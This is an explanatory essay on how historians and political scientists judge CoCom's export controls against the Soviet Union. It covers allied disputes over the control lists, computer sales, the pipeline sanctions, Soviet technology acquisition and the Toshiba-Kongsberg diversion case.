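# What historians and political scientists conclude about CoCom's effectiveness against the Soviet Union

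## What CoCom was and what counts as success

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was an informal committee through which the United States and its allies agreed which goods and technologies not to sell to the Soviet bloc. Its members settled the framework in November 1949, began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 and closed the committee on 31 March 1994. For much of that time the Soviet Union trailed the West in computing and other advanced technology, yet it remained a military superpower. Historians and political scientists still dispute how much of the lag CoCom caused, often because they disagree about what the controls were supposed to achieve.

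### Members, rules and lists

The United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg founded CoCom. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. These dates come from *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the CoCom chapter of *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, records that Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, which brought the membership to seventeen. Iceland was the only NATO country that stayed out. The European neutrals also stayed out. Sweden and Switzerland mattered most among them because their firms could supply some of the same products as members' firms, and both cooperated informally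 and somewhat unpredictably.

No treaty bound CoCom's members. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) called their arrangement a gentlemen's agreement and doubted that they had ever put it in writing. Several European governments doubted that the embargo was legal, and publicity might have forced some of them to withdraw because of domestic pressure or because the controls conflicted with their own laws. European officials told OTA that Italy was especially reluctant to admit its membership, although CoCom's president was Italian. The Italian Communist Party had won just under a third of the vote at the last general election.

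Because CoCom was not based on a treaty, it had no power to punish anyone. In the early years, American aid gave Western European governments some of the incentive to comply that a treaty might have provided. In 1949, US aid to Western Europe was worth more than three times Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block adding a product to the control list, the agreed list of things not to be sold without approval, or removing one from it. Exceptions, which permitted particular sales of listed items, also required unanimity. A firm applied to its own government, which took the case to Paris if it supported the sale, and delegates there considered requests weekly. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States, the member keenest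 on a strict embargo, asked for about half of them. OTA suggested this was because American firms led the world in computers, which were among the most frequent entries on the list. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the members stopped granting exceptions to the general embargo for the Soviet Union.

CoCom's unanimity rule could weaken enforcement. A panel of the US National Academies pointed out in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) that a single objection could oblige every other government to formally support a control it no longer believed in, which it would then enforce laxly.

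There were three lists. The munitions list took in all military items, and the atomic energy list took in reactors, their components and sources of fissionable material. Members seldom argued about either. The industrial list was the hard one, because it contained dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. In 1979 it had three grades:

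| Grade of the industrial list | What a member could do |
|---|---|
| List I | Sell only with an exception |
| List II | Sell up to a fixed quantity; more required an exception |
| List III | Sell, but watch the end use and report the sale to CoCom |

By the 1980s CoCom had finer grades of control. The strictest still required every member's consent to a sale, while the loosest let a government approve it alone and send CoCom monthly statistics. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, another chapter of the National Academies panel's 1987 study, sets out the criteria for listing a dual-use item. An item qualified if its main use was in making or operating arms, or if it contained unique know-how that would give arms production significant direct help. It also qualified if the Soviet bloc was short of it, the shortage hampered arms production, and the bloc was unlikely to end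 the shortage within a reasonable period. This last criterion directed the embargo at lasting Soviet shortages, where denying sales had some chance of delaying the Soviets.

According to an estimate that OTA reprinted, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976. These counts are only a rough guide to strictness, since one entry could cover computers of widely different power.

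CoCom's members closed it because the Cold War had ended, and their stated reasons do not show whether the embargo had worked. In *Export Controls and Non-proliferation Regimes in the Post-Cold War World* (1994), Lynn Davis, the US Under Secretary of State for International Security Affairs, told a Senate subcommittee that the Soviet Union had broken up, both sides were cutting their nuclear arsenals, and Western governments now wanted to help Russian reform rather than hold back Russia's economy. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had complained about CoCom at a summit in Vancouver. According to the official history of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser body that succeeded CoCom in 1996, the seventeen governments agreed in The Hague on 16 November 1993 to end CoCom because its East-West focus no longer suited the dangers they faced.

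### Strategic embargo and economic warfare

In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling defined export controls as measures meant "to reduce the military strength of another country sufficiently to warrant any costs" to the country that imposes them (quoted by the American diplomat Darrow Godeski Merton in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, 2025). Schelling included among those costs any loss of the imposing country's own military strength. By this definition, CoCom succeeded only if the harm it did to the Soviet Union was worth what the West gave up to inflict it.

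Schelling does not specify how the harm should come about, and Mastanduno's work on CoCom relies on a distinction between two strategies. A strategic embargo covers only items that directly strengthen the target's armed forces. Economic warfare, a phrase Schelling used for export controls in general, here means a broader ban that aims to weaken the target's whole economy and, through it, its military power. The American lists of early 1950, which Mastanduno describes in *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), could serve both strategies. List 1A contained 167 items of direct military use or advanced technology. List 1B contained about 300 items of general industrial importance, which a government that wanted only a strategic embargo would probably not have needed. The US government did want more than a strategic embargo, and this led to many of its later quarrels with its allies.

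In practice the line is hard to maintain. The historian Tor Egil Førland, in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* (1991), treats economic warfare as a continuum of policies, partly because resources can move from one use to another. Suppose a country needs a good for its military strategy but makes it inefficiently. Importing the good frees workers and materials for things the country makes better, including weapons. By this reasoning the good is "strategic" even if no soldier ever uses it. Førland observes that in both world wars, attempts to stop only goods that helped the enemy's war effort ended as embargoes on nearly everything.

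Grain is the standard difficult case. The National Academies panel acknowledged in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) that subsidised grain sales could free Soviet resources for the military. Some European officials told OTA that withholding wheat would be the most effective embargo, since the Soviet Union could always build equipment of some kind but could not produce a good harvest at will. The panel favoured controls on technologies with easily identified military uses because allies could agree on and enforce them. This is a sensible reason to limit controls to those technologies, though it does not refute the argument about grain.

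Førland also objects to calling CoCom a case of economic sanctions. Sanctions are meant to change a government's conduct, whereas CoCom was meant to weaken Soviet military capabilities. The US government sometimes used trade restrictions to punish Soviet behaviour, but it is unfair to rate CoCom as less effective because Soviet leaders did not become more agreeable.

### Four tests of success

What, then, would count as success? Writers on CoCom use at least four standards, and often slide from one to another without notice.

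One measure of success is cooperation, meaning whether the members agreed on a list and kept to it. OTA judged in 1979 that CoCom was viable though imperfect and had worked with reasonable success for nearly thirty years, despite having no sanctions. The National Academies panel was slightly more favourable in 1987, calling it "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" because the list was more up to date and most members were committed to observing it in trade with the East. These verdicts describe the behaviour of Western governments, though people sometimes quote them as evidence of damage to the Soviet Union.

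A much harsher standard is whether CoCom stopped the Soviet Union from becoming and remaining a military peer. Lind and Mastanduno write that by this standard it clearly failed, because Soviet forces threatened NATO for four decades. That is right, but the standard asks a great deal of a trade committee. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb before CoCom began work, and no embargo could take away the knowledge its engineers already had.

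Lead time is the number of years by which one side's technology is ahead of the other's, and preserving it is the more reasonable aim. NATO had chosen to offset the larger Soviet forces with better weapons, so a few years' advantage had real military value. OTA described a school of thought that considered the system to be working properly as long as it delayed Soviet acquisition of important technologies or made it difficult and costly. By this standard, a control can succeed even if the Soviet Union eventually acquires everything. Lind and Mastanduno find the answer on lead time "less clear-cut": the United States kept a lead, and controls plausibly helped. But a lead also grows when the leading country advances faster, and an embargo doesn't cause that.

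Another standard, Schelling's, is that the benefit of the controls should exceed the harm they do. That harm includes lost sales, quarrels between allies, and obstacles to trade within the West. Governments required licenses even for exports to friendly countries because they feared the goods would be re-exported to the Soviet bloc. The National Academies panel thought these restrictions harmed American economic interests and Western security enough that it wanted the cooperating countries to adopt common controls on exports to outsiders and trade much more freely with each other.

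A dispute over steel pipe shows that different tests of success can give very different results. In November 1962 the United States tried to delay the Friendship pipeline, which was to carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe, by stopping its allies from selling large-diameter pipe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew that Britain would refuse it in CoCom. The West German government made several companies cancel existing contracts. Britain ignored the NATO directive, and the United States could not stop Italy or Japan from selling similar pipe. The Soviet Union found other suppliers and expanded its own pipemaking. According to OTA, it completed the pipeline about a year late.

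The embargo delayed the pipeline by a year, a modest success if delay was the aim, since the pipeline supplied Soviet troops in Eastern Europe. It failed badly as an exercise in cooperation. OTA concluded that it had damaged relations between the United States and Western Europe for a marginal effect, and Europeans still remembered it in 1979. Many suspected that Washington had been protecting American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil. OTA thought this suspicion might be quite unfounded, but it still did harm. The new Soviet pipe mills may also have made later embargoes easier to withstand, which would offset some of the benefit of the delay. A historian could therefore cite the case as a success or a failure, depending on the test used, but it is weak evidence about CoCom's overall record because pipe was hardly advanced technology and the order did not go through CoCom.

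Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), the standard book on the subject, requires the same care. According to its publisher's description, it mainly examines how CoCom's members achieved effective cooperation. His 1988 article on the early years has a similar aim. It uses "strength" to mean American officials' ability to get their way against opposition at home and abroad, and most of it concerns their efforts to win allied support. Both works are very good evidence on the cooperation test, but they don't measure how much the controls harmed the Soviet Union and shouldn't be cited as if they did. When Mastanduno and Lind took up that question in 2025, they called it difficult to answer.

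### The missing comparison

CoCom's effect is hard to measure because nobody ever observed a Soviet Union with free access to Western technology. Any estimate of how many years CoCom set Soviet industry back therefore depends on assumptions about how that industry would have developed with such access.

OTA asked European and Japanese officials whether things would be different without CoCom. The general answer was "yes, but not much". West Germany, France and Japan would still have had national controls on military technology. Some military hardware might have leaked through, European governments would probably have relaxed their controls on dual-use goods, and the members would have lost a regular way to talk to one another. But the Soviet Union sold too little in the West to pay for many more imports. Businessmen agreed that little would have changed. One computer executive, who had received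 a Soviet offer for his firm to build a computer in Sverdlovsk, said that Soviet bureaucracy and the difficulty of installing machines in the provinces would have put him off even without CoCom.

These answers deserve some weight, since the shortage of hard currency was a real limit that had nothing to do with the embargo. They are still opinions, though, from governments that mostly wanted a narrower embargo and firms that wanted to sell. Others told OTA that without CoCom the Soviet Union would have been a more formidable military opponent. The officials were also describing a world without the committee in which each country kept its own controls, and a world with no controls at all would have differed more from what actually happened.

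Even the direction of CoCom's effect is less certain than it seems. The pipe embargo pushed the Soviet Union to build up its own capacity. OTA found that in most Soviet industries that had received significant Western technology, the gap with the West had not narrowed substantially in fifteen years, and suggested that imports might be replacing domestic innovation. If so, freer access could have brought quick gains in some factories but slower progress later. Other causes also affected the gap regardless of what CoCom did, above all the inefficiency of the Soviet economy and the speed of Western innovation. Merton argues that perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that the controls worked is how intensely the Soviets lobbied against them. This lobbying suggests that Soviet leaders thought the controls harmed them, but it doesn't show how much.

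OTA's main finding on the military question was that most observers of export licensing would agree Western technology had contributed to Soviet military capabilities, but that there was "no agreement" on the degree or significance of the contribution. Observers disagreed partly about facts, such as what an exported machine could do, and partly about Soviet capabilities and intentions. They also had no agreed standard to measure against, because the US government had never stated which military objectives the controls were to serve or what balance of forces it wanted. OTA doubted that anyone could conclusively determine the military risk of even a single proposed sale of dual-use technology, since the risk depended partly on what the buyer intended and how well the buyer's industry could use the purchase. It added that the West could probably have prevented these contributions altogether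 only by ending all trade with the communist world, which none of CoCom's European members was prepared to do.

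## How the allies disputed what to ban

CoCom's European members would not end trade with the Soviet bloc, so every few years they and the United States had to argue over which parts of it to ban. The United States typically wanted a longer list than its partners. The National Academies panel attributed this to American investment in strategic technology, leadership of the alliance and security interests beyond it. The panel also suggested that Washington produced more proposals because it had a much larger export control bureaucracy.

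Western European governments had more to lose from a long list of banned exports. Lind and Mastanduno note that trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most a tenth of CoCom members' total trade, but the Soviet Union was a major market for certain firms. After the war, Britain needed Soviet timber for housing and could offer machinery in return, which helped protect the pound, according to *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a study of British government files on export controls. The members also disagreed about how threatening the Soviet Union was, and European governments argued that trade would improve relations with it. By that reasoning, a broad embargo would make the West less safe as well as poorer.

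### How the list grew and shrank

The CIA's *List of Export Control Lists (U.S., U.K. and International)* shows that an "Anglo-French list" of early 1949 preceded CoCom's first agreed list that November. By January 1952, CoCom's list had more than tripled. The Korean War had made the Soviet threat look more urgent, and American officials wanted to weaken the whole Soviet war economy.

Britain led the effort to shorten the embargo list. In July 1954 Peter Thorneycroft, the British trade minister, told Parliament that the government wanted to deny the Soviet bloc goods that would significantly strengthen its "power of aggression" and to expand other trade, according to Hansard (1954), the official parliamentary record. In April a State Department telegram had reported that American views on the procedure for the review had generally prevailed. Delegates would examine the lists category by category,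 and several governments had agreed to keep quotas on some goods that they would not ban outright.

Thorneycroft announced the result later in July. According to Hansard, the embargo list would fall from about 250 items to 170 on 16 August, and the quota list from 90 to 20. Governments would only monitor exports of another 60 items. When an MP asked whether a third fewer items meant a third less by value, Thorneycroft replied that the two were difficult to compare, partly because the negotiators had also redefined some of the remaining items.

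In return for the shorter list, the members agreed to enforce it better. Countries that had let goods pass freely through their ports would introduce controls like those Britain had used since 1951. Britain would start to control deals in which its traders bought goods abroad and sold them to the Soviet bloc. A State Department telegram from the negotiations called improved enforcement "an essential objective" of the readjustment.

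A separate, stricter list for China dated from the Korean War. British MPs were already questioning this "China differential" in 1954, and one asked how many goods were reaching China through the Soviet bloc. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025), a study based on archives in five countries, reports that CoCom's members dropped the differential in 1957. In the late 1960s, the members introduced a new one, covering 42 items, to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. By March 1975 they had removed every item from it except computers.

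Early in 1958 Britain prepared to ask for much deeper cuts to the Soviet list. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 353d Meeting of the National Security Council*, American officials expected Britain to propose dropping 43 percent of List I, leaving aside munitions and atomic energy, and abolishing Lists II and III. They understood that the British no longer thought it worthwhile to try to slow the growth of Soviet industry, which amounted to a direct rejection of economic warfare.

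After five months of argument, the members cut the embargo list from 181 items to 118. Time's *Cutting the List* reported that they also lifted all limits on quantities, though some goods were again subject to quotas by 1979. The cut allowed sales of civil aircraft, all kinds of trucks, oil refinery equipment, turbines, diesel engines and slower tankers. Nobody expected trade to boom, as British trade with communist countries had more than doubled in seven years and still made up only 2.6 percent of British exports.

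The quarrel then died down. Britain and the United States agreed to avoid further "large-scale public disagreement", according to a State Department note. At the review that began in October 1959, the members removed five items and added five, leaving the total at around 120, according to another State Department *Editorial Note*. Lind and Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked "reasonably well" in the 1960s because the members had settled on a narrow strategic embargo. They are judging cooperation among the members, not harm to the Soviet Union. The chapter titles of Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* similarly place the failure of economic warfare in the 1950s, the consolidation of the strategic embargo from 1958 to 1968, and decline after that.

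### Computers

The 1959 review left five electronics items unresolved, and electronics became the hardest part of the list to settle. CoCom had begun to control computers in 1958, the same year it lifted controls on many other goods. A computer could help design a nuclear warhead or run a payroll, and the members could not agree on how to separate these uses.

British and French firms wanted Eastern European customers partly because American companies led the world computer market. The historian Frank Cain has documented how the United States opposed British computer sales to the Soviet Union in 1961, 1968 and the early 1970s, and to China in 1965 and 1966. Cappiello (2010) argues in her master's thesis, *Minding the Gap*, that Western European pressure eventually led the United States to allow some computer trade with Eastern Europe. By about 1967, she writes, Washington was willing to license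 production lines for low-performance computers there.

At a CoCom meeting in November 1968, the British delegate proposed looser controls on computers not intended for weapons or space exploration. The American delegate objected that communist countries might use sophisticated machines to develop nuclear weapons and missiles anyway. Gong reports that two months later British officials told Washington they could accept tighter controls on component technology and production equipment, but not on finished computers.

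Export controls threatened possible sales by International Computers Limited (ICL), which the British government had helped create in 1968 by merging nearly all of the country's computer makers. In the winter of 1969 its chairman, John Wall, returned from Moscow hoping for orders worth £50–100 million from Eastern Europe over five years. ICL's machines contained American components, so the United States could block the sales. Wall begged the government not to let IBM learn of his plans, since he expected IBM to lobby against the licenses. The prime minister, Harold Wilson, wanted "maximum pressure" on the Americans and was prepared to consider exporting the computers even if they refused.

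In 1970 the United States vetoed the sale of two ICL computers to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov because they contained American parts. Edward Heath, Wilson's successor, appealed personally to President Nixon, reminding him of an earlier remark that such sales mattered more to the smaller British economy. Nixon gave way after two months, but on condition that Britain support "tight controls" on computers at the next list review, which meant giving up some of its freedom to argue for a shorter list.

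France acted more independently. The French state had built up its own computer company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), partly because the United States had refused to supply IBM machines that would have helped the French hydrogen bomb programme. CII wanted to sell and manufacture computers in Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Romania. France went ahead in Romania without CoCom's approval.

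### Why the allies complied

The allies kept to the list surprisingly well given how much they disliked it. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson argued in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968) that the United States pressed them into it with an implicit threat to withhold aid. The threat had a legal basis. Wallerstein and Snyder explain in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* that under the Battle Act of 1951, a country that refused to help control strategic exports to the Soviet Union could lose American economic assistance. Bown (2023) also links the easy unanimity of CoCom's early years to the allies' financial dependence on the United States.

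The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits others, such as fear of war, because aid and fear were both high when the list expanded and both had fallen by the time the members cut it in 1954. Aid also cannot explain why the members stayed in CoCom for almost forty years after their trade with Eastern Europe had become worth more than the aid.

Mastanduno puts more weight on American leadership, including its restraint. He and Lind argue that in the late 1950s and 1960s Washington prioritized alliance unity, generally accepted its partners' wish for a short list of banned goods, and negotiated with them over enforcement. This explains the calm of those years better than American aid does, since aid was small by then. It explains the early 1950s less well, because the United States showed little restraint then.

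Historians who have worked in European archives, including Førland, Vibeke Sørensen and Ian Jackson, give the Europeans a larger part in shaping the controls. Sørensen's 1989 article on the years 1947–51 presents the Anglo-American controversy as a conflict between economic recovery and containment. Jackson's *The Economic Cold War* (2001), which draws on British and American records, describes repeated clashes between two governments with different commercial and strategic views of the Soviet Union. The lists of 1954 and 1958 are good evidence of European influence, which clashes alone do not prove. Britain asked for large cuts and got many of them, although any member could have blocked them.

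British files show that some officials also had their own reasons to keep CoCom, apart from American pressure. One wrote that it was in Britain's interest to keep CoCom as an alternative to "a general free-for-all among our competitors". Another feared that without it British industry would try to outbid foreign rivals in Eastern markets, against Britain's own security interests, and added that other countries might be less scrupulous. Officials could hold this view and still have a low opinion of the embargo itself. Christopher Ewart-Biggs, a British diplomat in Paris, wondered whether CoCom was a "bureaucratic coelacanth kept alive by the Americans" that merely made Soviet weapons slightly more expensive.

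American pressure therefore probably explains the length of the early lists better than it explains CoCom's survival. The pressure continued after American aid ended, as the Serpukhov sale shows, but by 1970 it depended on American components that British firms had chosen to buy, and it worked only on products that contained them.

### Exceptions and the turn to know-how

The agreement of the 1960s weakened during détente, the easing of East-West tension in the 1970s. Members increasingly asked for exceptions instead of fighting over the list. Mastanduno and Lind, using data from Mastanduno's book, report that exceptions grew to thousands a year. In one case, the Nixon administration allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings.

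As the United States asked for more exceptions, other members did too, and some ignored CoCom altogether. France later defended a sale of milling machines by arguing that they were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente was "in vogue", and that CoCom "did not work very well". Many Europeans suspected that the United States used exceptions to get its own firms into markets first. The National Academies panel looked for evidence of this on its visits to Europe and Asia but found none. Even unfounded suspicion could weaken CoCom, which had no formal penalties, because firms that thought their rivals were cheating had less reason to follow the rules.

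In 1976 a Pentagon task force chaired by J. Fred Bucy of the electronics company Texas Instruments recommended that controls concentrate less on finished products and more on know-how, key production equipment, and turnkey plants, which are complete factories that foreign suppliers hand over ready to run. Its report, usually called the Bucy report, defined technology as the specific know-how needed to design and manufacture a product. A country that learns to make computers, rather than just buying one, can equip its army with them and improve the design.

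Congress wrote these recommendations into the Export Administration Act of 1979. The idea had precedents in Britain. In 1966 the government had warned manufacturers in bold print not to reveal know-how to visitors from communist countries, and its position on computers in 1969 rested on much the same distinction. But Mastanduno found little support for the report when he interviewed British officials. They could accept that know-how mattered without wanting Washington to decide how much of it to restrict.

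The new approach lengthened the American list, although its reduced emphasis on finished goods might have shortened it. The Defense Department drew up a Military Critical Technologies List with fifteen broad areas, from software to underwater systems. The Bucy report had argued that even commercial computers deserved control, because their widespread use would improve the Soviet population's "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology, and that reasoning made almost any computer strategic.

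### Afghanistan, personal computers and the pipeline

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States tried to rebuild CoCom, which Wallerstein and Snyder describe as having been "semi-moribund" by the end of détente. In January 1982 the members held their first high-level meeting in 25 years, followed by others in 1983 and 1985. They added robotics, software, telephone switching equipment and certain machine tools to the list. They also added machinery for making semiconductors, the sort of item the Bucy report had emphasised.

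The allies disagreed over personal computers. The U.S. Defense Department insisted on controlling their export, although *The Economist* pointed out in 1984 that anyone could buy one "at a thousand different places". By the mid-1980s the members had settled a ten-year dispute over computers by removing lower-level ones from the list. This gave the Europeans much of what they wanted on cheap machines, while the Americans kept controls on more powerful ones. The National Academies panel considered this compromise perhaps the most important improvement in CoCom.

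The United States was much less accommodating outside CoCom than within it. Several Western European governments were backing a pipeline that would bring them Siberian gas, and their firms had contracts to equip it. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and barred American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 it extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that manufactured under American licenses. The wider ban required European companies to break contracts that their own governments had approved.

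Those governments called the extension a violation of international law and threatened retaliation. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and usually a close ally of President Reagan, said that her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The British also resented that the United States kept selling wheat to the Soviet Union. The governments then told their firms to ignore the ban and fulfil the contracts. The United States lifted the sanctions in November 1982.

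Antony Blinken, later US Secretary of State, concluded in a 1987 book on the crisis that the embargo had left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected". American firms suffered more. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), the machinery maker Caterpillar had a contract for 200 pipelaying machines worth about $100 million and could not win back its Soviet business afterwards. General Electric recovered its European customers, but its Italian and West German licensees began looking for other suppliers or developing their own equipment.

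The United States imposed the gas pipeline sanctions outside CoCom to punish Soviet conduct, and its allies had never agreed to ban the equipment. In 1982 these governments refused to comply with the sanctions but worked with the United States to tighten controls on military technology. The National Academies panel thought that CoCom's recovery survived the uproar because no member seriously doubted that advanced dual-use technology could help the Soviet military. American pressure achieved a good deal when the allies agreed on the military risk, but very little otherwise.

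### Do lists always expand?

Lind and Mastanduno argue that a selective embargo is unlikely to stay selective. Military and civilian industry overlap, so officials can nearly always find a reason to add another product. Leaders also turn to export controls during foreign policy crises. Politicians can embarrass an official for allowing a harmful sale far more easily than for blocking a harmless one. As the list grows, they argue, enforcement becomes harder and allies lose interest in it.

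The item counts only partly support this. The last large cuts came in 1990 and 1991, as the Cold War ended. In June 1990 the members removed 38 of 116 categories, after talks in February had stalled largely because of American reluctance, as Tech Monitor reported at the time. According to a later National Academies study, they also committed to a much shorter "core list", which they adopted in 1991. The early counts and the 1976 figure below come from OTA's *Multilateral Export Control Policy*.

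| Date | Items under embargo | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | OTA |
| January 1952 | 285 | OTA |
| Before the 1954 cut | about 250 | Hansard |
| After the 1954 cut | about 170 | Hansard |
| Before the 1958 cut | 181 | Time |
| After the 1958 cut | 118 | Time |
| 1976 | 149 | OTA |
| Before the June 1990 cut | 116 categories | Tech Monitor |
| After the June 1990 cut | 78 categories | Tech Monitor |

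These figures come from different counts, and the 1990 categories may be broader than the earlier items, but the direction of the main changes is clear. In the 1950s the members cut the list by more than half while the Cold War continued, then kept it close to that length for years. Lists do not inevitably grow, and Lind and Mastanduno acknowledge that Washington deferred to its partners in this period. An early CIA description of the controls is more accurate: the lists had "grown and contracted" with the international situation. The causes Lind and Mastanduno identify do push lists to grow, most strongly when Washington is alarmed, but determined allies can reverse their effects.

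Their claim about enforcement has better support. In 1954 the members agreed to cut the list and tighten enforcement as part of the same bargain. In the 1980s many officials in Europe and Asia told the National Academies panel that the list far exceeded what CoCom could control. The panel thought this encouraged laxness among officials and firms. The 1970s fit this claim less well, because discipline declined even though the list had grown by only about 30 items since 1958.

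However, an embargo on a fast-moving technology can become broader even if nobody adds an item to the list, and item counts miss this growth. The entry for integrated circuits covered a few specialised products when CoCom adopted it, but covered more every year as manufacturers put the circuits into ordinary goods. British industry complained that at the existing pace of revision the circuits would still be on the list "when they are as common as lamps". Members had to keep cutting the list just to stop the embargo from broadening.

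## What the Soviet Union obtained and how well it used it

A shorter list was easier to enforce, but Soviet buyers who could not get a listed item openly could still steal it, smuggle it or look for a legal substitute. How far this undermined the embargo depends on what they obtained and how well Soviet industry used it.

### Espionage, diversion and legal sales

The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, part of a 1987 panel study of export controls, distinguishes espionage, diversion and legal sales as channels through which the Soviet Union obtained Western technology. Espionage is the theft of classified information or of items directly relevant to weapons. Diversion is the illegal shipment of a controlled but unclassified item to a forbidden user, by smuggling or through a chain of re-exports that becomes harder to trace at each step. Legal sales include licensed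 trade and re-exports from countries that had no controls of their own.

After reviewing US intelligence, the panel concluded that espionage contributed most to Soviet military capability, followed by diversion and then purchases of uncontrolled technology. Export controls do little against espionage, because a licensing office can refuse a shipment but can't stop an engineer from copying a blueprint. A stolen radar design is therefore poor evidence that CoCom failed, though such thefts limit what any embargo can achieve. The panel argued that these thefts could not justify tighter controls on dual-use goods.

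Diversion is a fairer test of CoCom's enforcement. The panel described a West German trader, Richard Mueller, who at one point reportedly had more than 75 firms buying Western equipment for the Soviet bloc. Between 1978 and 1983 they delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth many millions of dollars. Late in 1983 he tried to ship seven VAX computers, American machines useful for designing chips, to the Soviet Union through companies in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through. Customs services had too few inspectors for the volume of trade, and recognising a mislabelled machine took technical skill. The panel thought tips from businessmen were perhaps the best defence, and that governments had done too little to ask for them.

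### The Farewell papers

Much of what the West knew about Soviet collection of Western technology came from a KGB officer code-named Farewell, who passed internal documents to France in 1981. The documents described a system run by the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons development. Designers in twelve industries requested particular Western documents or pieces of equipment. The commission approved and funded the requests, then assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence or other collectors. Each year it reported the results to the Soviet leadership.

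The US Defense Department published much of this information in a white paper in September 1985. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent copies to outside contacts and hinted that his agency had written it. The text is attached to Gates's *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985).

Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests between 1976 and 1980, about half the total, according to the National Academies panel. The white paper gives an annual success rate of about a third for the early 1980s. The two figures are compatible because collectors kept pursuing unmet requests and could meet them in a later year.

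The panel also reported that about 70 percent of the acquired items were under export control. But according to the white paper, this share covers only the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most significant for military research, which met just 5 to 10 percent of the 3,500 requests. The share also counts classified material stolen by spies along with goods that evaded CoCom's controls, so it does not measure how much got through the embargo.

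The panel warned that Soviet officials were reporting to superiors and might have inflated the programme's successes. Ministries also estimated how much money each acquisition had saved them, and managers tended to overstate savings to make themselves look important. The white paper nevertheless considered the estimates conservative, since they probably left out capital costs. Large figures also suited the Defense Department, which wanted tighter controls. Another Pentagon study of 1985 tried to put a money value on the losses, but the panel found its method and conclusions unconvincing.

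Even if the Soviet figures are accurate, much of what the Soviet Union collected did little for its weapons. According to those figures, collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents between 1976 and 1980, and Soviet industry used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents to improve military hardware.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most notorious diversion supplied a Soviet shipyard with machines for shaping propellers. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) traces it to John Walker, an American navy man who spied for the KGB and revealed that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. A Soviet trade organisation then looked for machine tools that could make quieter propellers. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, in early 1980 according to Wrubel, or in autumn 1979 according to *Stille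 propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies.

Wako Koeki found a supplier in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines that could shape propellers up to 11 metres across. The machines could control movement along nine axes at once, so they could cut complicated curved surfaces precisely. CoCom allowed only two axes. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that guided the machines, under a contract signed on 24 April 1981 and worth about $2 million.

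Both companies told their governments that they were exporting two-axis equipment for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Wicken explains that customs services lacked the means to inspect such goods physically and relied on the companies' honesty and paperwork. Toshiba Machine delivered the machines to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and the first half of 1984.

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) lists a second sale, dated April 1983, of four five-axis machines that Toshiba Machine disguised as drilling machines. They were working by late 1984. The first four machines cost $17.4 million and the second four $10.7 million.

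Sources date the discovery differently, partly because governments knew about the sale long before the public did. Wako Koeki's former Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, wrote to CoCom about the sale in December 1985. American officials complained to Japan in the first half of 1986 and again that December, and Japan rejected the allegations both times. In January 1987 the United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris. The chronology of the American complaints comes from *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's internal journal by an analyst whose name the agency has withheld.

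The Toshiba case became public in the spring of 1987, but the exact day is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* dates the disclosure to March. Wrubel dates it to 27 April, when a Detroit newspaper printed the story. According to the CIA analyst's chronology, American press reports had appeared by April.

Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, and the US Congress passed sanctions against the firms in August 1988. The penalties in Japan's courts were milder. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,700 and gave two executives suspended sentences for supplying parts and software after the sale. The time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had already passed.

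The often-quoted damage figure of $30 billion is the top of a Pentagon official's range. The official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion on anti-submarine warfare over the next fifteen to twenty years to compensate. A congressman also reached $30 billion by counting 30 extra submarines at $1 billion each, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). Other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion.

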